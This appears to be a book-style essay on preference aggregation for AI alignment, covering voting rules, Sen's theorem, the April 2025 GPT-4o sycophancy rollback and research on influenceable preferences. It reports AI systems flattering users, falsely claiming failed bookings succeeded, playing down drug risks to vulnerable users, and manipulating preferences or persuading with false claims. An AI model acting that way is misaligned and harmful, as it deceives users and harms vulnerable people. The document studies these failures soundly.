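The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Suppose 100 people rank three suggestions for dinner. Sixty prefer curry to pasta and pasta to stew, and the other 40 prefer pasta to stew and stew to curry. Curry is preferred to each of the others by 60% of people, so its average score is 60%. Pasta is preferred to curry by 40% and to stew by 100%, so it averages 70% and wins, although most people would rather have curry.

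The result also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose the language model writes three more versions of the curry suggestion in slightly different words, and people have no preference among the four. Each curry version now scores 54% and pasta 52%, so curry wins even though nobody's taste has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models routinely produce such near-copies. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but designers then have to specify what counts as close.

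Real systems have to judge answers that nobody has rated, so they score answers by features that many answers share instead of giving each answer its own score. Researchers have proved that this can break unanimity, because the learned scores can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always guarantee both unanimity and private rights, but a system trained this way may guarantee neither.

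It has no place for private rights because the formula counts every rater equally, even on matters that concern only the user. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to training on human feedback and concludes that no system trained democratically can respect everybody's private preferences. He recommends building systems for particular groups of users instead. This conclusion is too strong for many everyday requests. The theorem applies when one outcome has to serve everyone, but a chatbot can give Vera a recipe for beans and Max a recipe for steak. The theorem does become relevant when one person asks for help with something that concerns another, as Edwin would if he asked how to get Angelina to leave the judge.

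Developers can also fit the scores to each user from a handful of that user's ratings, which helps with recipes. But if Edwin and Angelina each had a personal assistant, this would give the assistants better information about the couple's conflict without resolving it.

Ratings also don't show how much people care. If raters split evenly between two answers, a single comparison per person doesn't show whether they feel strongly or hardly care. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to find out. Other methods explicitly handle cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Maximal lotteries, for example, choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the majorities. That would be a reasonable way for friends to choose a restaurant, but a poor way for Angelina to choose a husband. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)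 describes some of this work as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

A different approach is to collect people's reasons instead of their votes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Each person's answer became a card that described what the AI should pay attention to, such as whether it could help the girl find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for that question. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own card wasn't judged the wisest. The study didn't train a model on the cards, so it doesn't show how such a model would behave.

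### How much each rule contains

None of these rules lists anyone's favourite dishes, but they differ greatly in size. The United States Code, which contains most federal statutes, has roughly 20 million words, or about 120 megabytes of plain text. If each of the 500 participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues wrote one 100-word card, the cards would take up about 300 kilobytes, or 100 kilobytes for each of the three questions. A system that learns from ratings can work by adding only a set of weights to the features of an existing language model. With 4,096 features and 16 bits per weight, the weights take 8 kilobytes, but the language model itself may take 20 gigabytes.

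| Rule | Rough size | What happens when nobody has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners must agree | One line | They stay single |
| Obey the law | 120 megabytes as a copy, one line as a reference | Usually, people may do it until a court or parliament objects |
| Prevent disasters and let people be | One line, plus the meaning of "dangerous" | People sort it out themselves |
| Learn from ratings | 8 kilobytes, plus 20 gigabytes for the language model | The model extends the ratings it has and otherwise keeps its old habits |
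| Cards that describe values | 100 kilobytes per question | Somebody has to extend them from similar questions |

All of these are smaller than the 68 gigabytes that everyone's lasting tastes in 100 dishes might fill, unless the cards have to cover about 700,000 questions. So Dmytry's suggestion still saves a lot of space even with a rule about who decides what. The one-line rules, like "make me a nice dinner", rely on the reader to supply most of the information.

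The last column matters more than the sizes because no list of rights covers everything. When a model is trained on ratings, the default comes from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If two answers get the same score, the trained model gives them in the same ratio as before training. Its behaviour on questions no rater considered therefore depends partly on what people happened to write on the internet.

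Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a room in a place with no custom about smoking. An AI that stays out of it has in effect decided in the smoker's favour, because the smoker will smoke. Suppose a cigarette is worth £5 to the smoker and clean air is worth £8 to the non-smoker. If they can bargain easily, the air will be clean whoever has the right to decide. But if the smoker has that right, the non-smoker has to pay at least £5 for clean air.

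The economist Michael Farrell suggested grouping all possible outcomes so that those in the same group differ only in private matters. Society would choose the group and individuals would choose within it. This works well for shirt colours, but for smoking someone first has to decide whether it is private, and Farrell expected people to fight over such questions for as long as there is politics. Gotoh and colleagues propose that people should vote on procedures as well as outcomes, so that someone could say they would rather stay single by choice than because of a ban. They show that this can produce an agreed set of rights, but only if people's preferences meet certain conditions.

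New technology will keep producing cases that nobody has voted on. Suppose Angelina marries the judge, and Edwin asks an AI for a companion with her face and voice, promising never to show it to anyone. Edwin would say this concerns only him, and Angelina would probably disagree. If the law doesn't mention such companions, an AI that follows the law will make one. So will Armstrong's nanny, if it fulfils such requests at all, since no disaster would follow. A model trained on ratings might refuse because the request resembles others that raters disliked, or agree because it resembles a request for a portrait. To let people decide, the AI would first have to know whether the decision is partly Angelina's.

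## Letting users' approval decide: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A decision that concerns only one person can still go wrong if the machine carrying it out is rewarded for that person's approval. Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added those clicks to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. This gave users more say in how the model behaved, but the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

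### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so the clicks may be only part of the cause.

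OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

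Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave generally good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just taught the model to get good ratings. Under OpenAI's written rules, its models should respect users' decisions and avoid sycophancy, but training won't necessarily produce a model that follows those rules.

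Users' feedback also helped to get the update withdrawn. OpenAI monitored their comments over the weekend and afterwards thanked the people who had spoken up. So the incident doesn't show that people can't judge an assistant. Rating one answer with a click is different from forming an opinion over several days, and OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Two ways to earn approval

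A cook who wants compliments can make better soup, but can also praise the diner's palate, avoid mentioning that the soup came from a tin, or serve it so often that the diner grows fond of it. If the diner's rating is the only measure of success, all of these count equally. An AI can learn similar behavior without planning it, because training strengthens whatever earned approval before.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models side with people who ask for advice. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every case, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The Decoder describes an example from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree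 in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right to think they were in the right. In an expanded version published in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that flattery made people less willing to make amends.

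The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. That person can't rate the chatbot's replies, so training on users' thumbs-up clicks reflects that person's interests only if the user considers them.

### Preferences that depend on the machine

Flattery satisfies people's existing wish to hear that they are right. An AI might also gain approval by changing what people wish for.

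An assistance game treats a person's tastes, θ, as fixed, so the machine only has to find out what they are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the machine's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. They also assume the machine knows every possible θ and how its actions lead from one to another, so the problems they find don't come from ignorance of what people like.

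The problems arise because a person may now score the same event in several ways. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first theory at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three. No plan is best by the standards of both the old Bob and the new one.

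The same thing could happen with dinner. Suppose a robot cook makes perfect porridge every time, because porridge is easy, but only fairly good curry. A diner rates the curry 6 out of 10 and the porridge 2. After five porridge dinners and some friendly talk about oats, she would rate porridge 9 and curry 3. The cook is planning 30 dinners, and its choice depends on which of her tastes count:

| Tastes used to score the dinners | 30 curries | 30 porridges | The cook serves |
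|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 180 | 60 | Curry |
| Hers at each dinner | 180 | 235 | Porridge |
| Hers at the end | 180 | 270 | Porridge |

If her tastes at each dinner count, the cook loses points on the first five porridges and gains afterwards, so teaching her to like porridge raises its total score if it plans at least 12 dinners. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine can do better on average after changing the person's preferences than it ever could before, changing them raises its total score over a long enough period. Losing fewer points during the teaching only shortens the period needed.

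If the dinners are judged by her tastes at the end of the month, teaching her to like porridge comes out ahead from the fifth dinner on. The cook is no longer penalized for the porridges she disliked at the time, because she now remembers the month fondly.

Using her initial tastes gives the right answer here but fails when people change for their own reasons. Suppose she loved porridge at first and then discovered curry on holiday. The cook would keep serving porridge, and after five bowls she would like it again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

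Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his original self wanted to be a poet.

The table doesn't show whether the cook has done anything wrong. If the porridge were broccoli and the diner were four years old, many parents would see the same numbers as the result of a good upbringing. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, since the mathematics of his case also fits a story in which the influence seems welcome.

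### What models learned from simulated users

An AI doesn't have to be very capable to find such strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had other language models play users who gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and repeatedly trained it on the results. They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

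| The simulated user | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Encouragement | Encourage it and leave out the harm |
| Wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Later answers, if the user tried it and enjoyed it | Play down the risks so that the user tries it |
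| Asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds of training. At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic in the first row, because many people with a drug problem would value honest advice, so the researchers repeated that test with fewer vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from clues about their character and encouraged only them, while giving the others suitable advice. The model's skill at recognising people, which cousin_it thought a friendly AI would need, made it more dangerous to vulnerable users.

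Averages can hide harm of this kind. Nobody knows what share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users are vulnerable, but if it were 2%, that would be 10 million people, and a trial with 1,000 users would include only about 20 of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the problem either, since the model scored the same on them as it had before the training.

The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. It stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

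These results show what training on bad feedback can do, but they don't measure how common such feedback is. No real users took part, and the training mainly rewarded user approval, whereas OpenAI combined it with other signals. But a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after the same kind of training.

### Measured effects on real people

Social media companies had been ranking posts by users' behaviour for years before OpenAI's update. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this behaviour with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users, and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm favoured posts it predicted people would engage with, for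 example by replying or lingering.

When the researchers asked people which posts they wanted to see, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the latest posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred its political choices less, by 0.18. Those political posts were also angrier than the latest ones and left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so people's revealed and stated preferences differed on politics.

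Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger, mainly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. It is unclear whether any of this changes people for long. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

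A thumbs-up is already a stated preference, so replacing clicks with stated preferences would not have been enough to save OpenAI's update. A conversation can also change what people say they want, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed. In this June 2026 preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, AI models and people tried to change strangers' minds about British policies. Fifty-six leading competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p, and an AI by 21.3p.

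The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation therefore rarely changes someone permanently, though an assistant that people use every day could renew its influence. The researchers had also told these models to persuade, whereas training a model for approval encourages persuasion only when it improves the model's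 ratings.

### Remedies and the standard they need

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a machine when preferences can change. Each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the machine sometimes can't do anything.

One way is to count only uninfluenced choices, so that the cook serves the tastes the diner would have had without the cook. Nobody can observe those tastes, and advertisements and friends would have influenced them anyway. Accepting those influences as natural while treating the cook's as interference requires a judgement about which influences are legitimate. Under this rule the cook would also get no credit for improving the diner's tastes, and nor would an AI tutor or therapist for changing people, which is its purpose. A stricter version forbids the machine to change preferences at all. A cook could hardly work under that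 rule, because people come to like what they eat, so even one new dish could break it.

Another remedy is to ask people later, and OpenAI promised after the incident to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This works when the harm becomes obvious. The traveller with no ticket will find out at the airport, and readers eventually lose trust in a site that feeds them misleading headlines. But it doesn't help when the assistant succeeds in changing what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction soothes her worries about her health, because that is easier than continuing to encourage her. She ends up eating fast food and is sincerely content, although she would have been horrified at the start, so asking her later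 favours her new preferences over her original ones.

Designers could instead limit how much influence the machine has. If the porridge cook planned only a week ahead, teaching the diner to like porridge wouldn't be worthwhile when each dinner is judged by the diner's tastes at the time. But flattery works within a single answer, and Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to manipulate people in conversations of one or two exchanges. Slowing an AI to human speed reduced its persuasiveness to that of champion debaters, which is still considerable. Whoever chooses that limit has to decide that a champion debater's influence is acceptable, even when half of what the debater says is false.

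Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule. The machine may follow a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no machine, under every set of preferences she could come to have. Suppose the diner would make toast without the cook, and would rate it 4 whatever her other tastes. Thirty curries break the rule because the porridge lover she might become would rate them 3 each. Thirty porridges break it because she now rates them 2 each. If the cook serves only these two dishes, at least 5 and at most 15 of the dinners must be porridge. The minimum satisfies a porridge lover who doesn't exist yet, but eating five porridges is enough to turn the diner into one. If the diner rated toast 5, no mixture would pass, and the cook could do nothing. To avoid such results, someone has to decide which possible versions of a person should be able to veto a plan.

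People could decide for themselves how a machine may influence them. The diner might say, "Teach me to like vegetables, but not whatever is easiest for you." If the cook obeyed, that would rule out the porridge. Carroll and colleagues think it would be useful to let people state such wishes directly, which their model doesn't yet allow. But a machine could influence these wishes too, so its designers would need a rule about which permissions count. They might accept only permission that the diner gives before the teaching starts, knowing what the cook stands to gain. That rule is sensible, and similar to what people expect of a doctor with a financial interest in a treatment. But the designers can't derive it from the diner's ratings, because once she loves porridge, she may well approve of how she came to love it.
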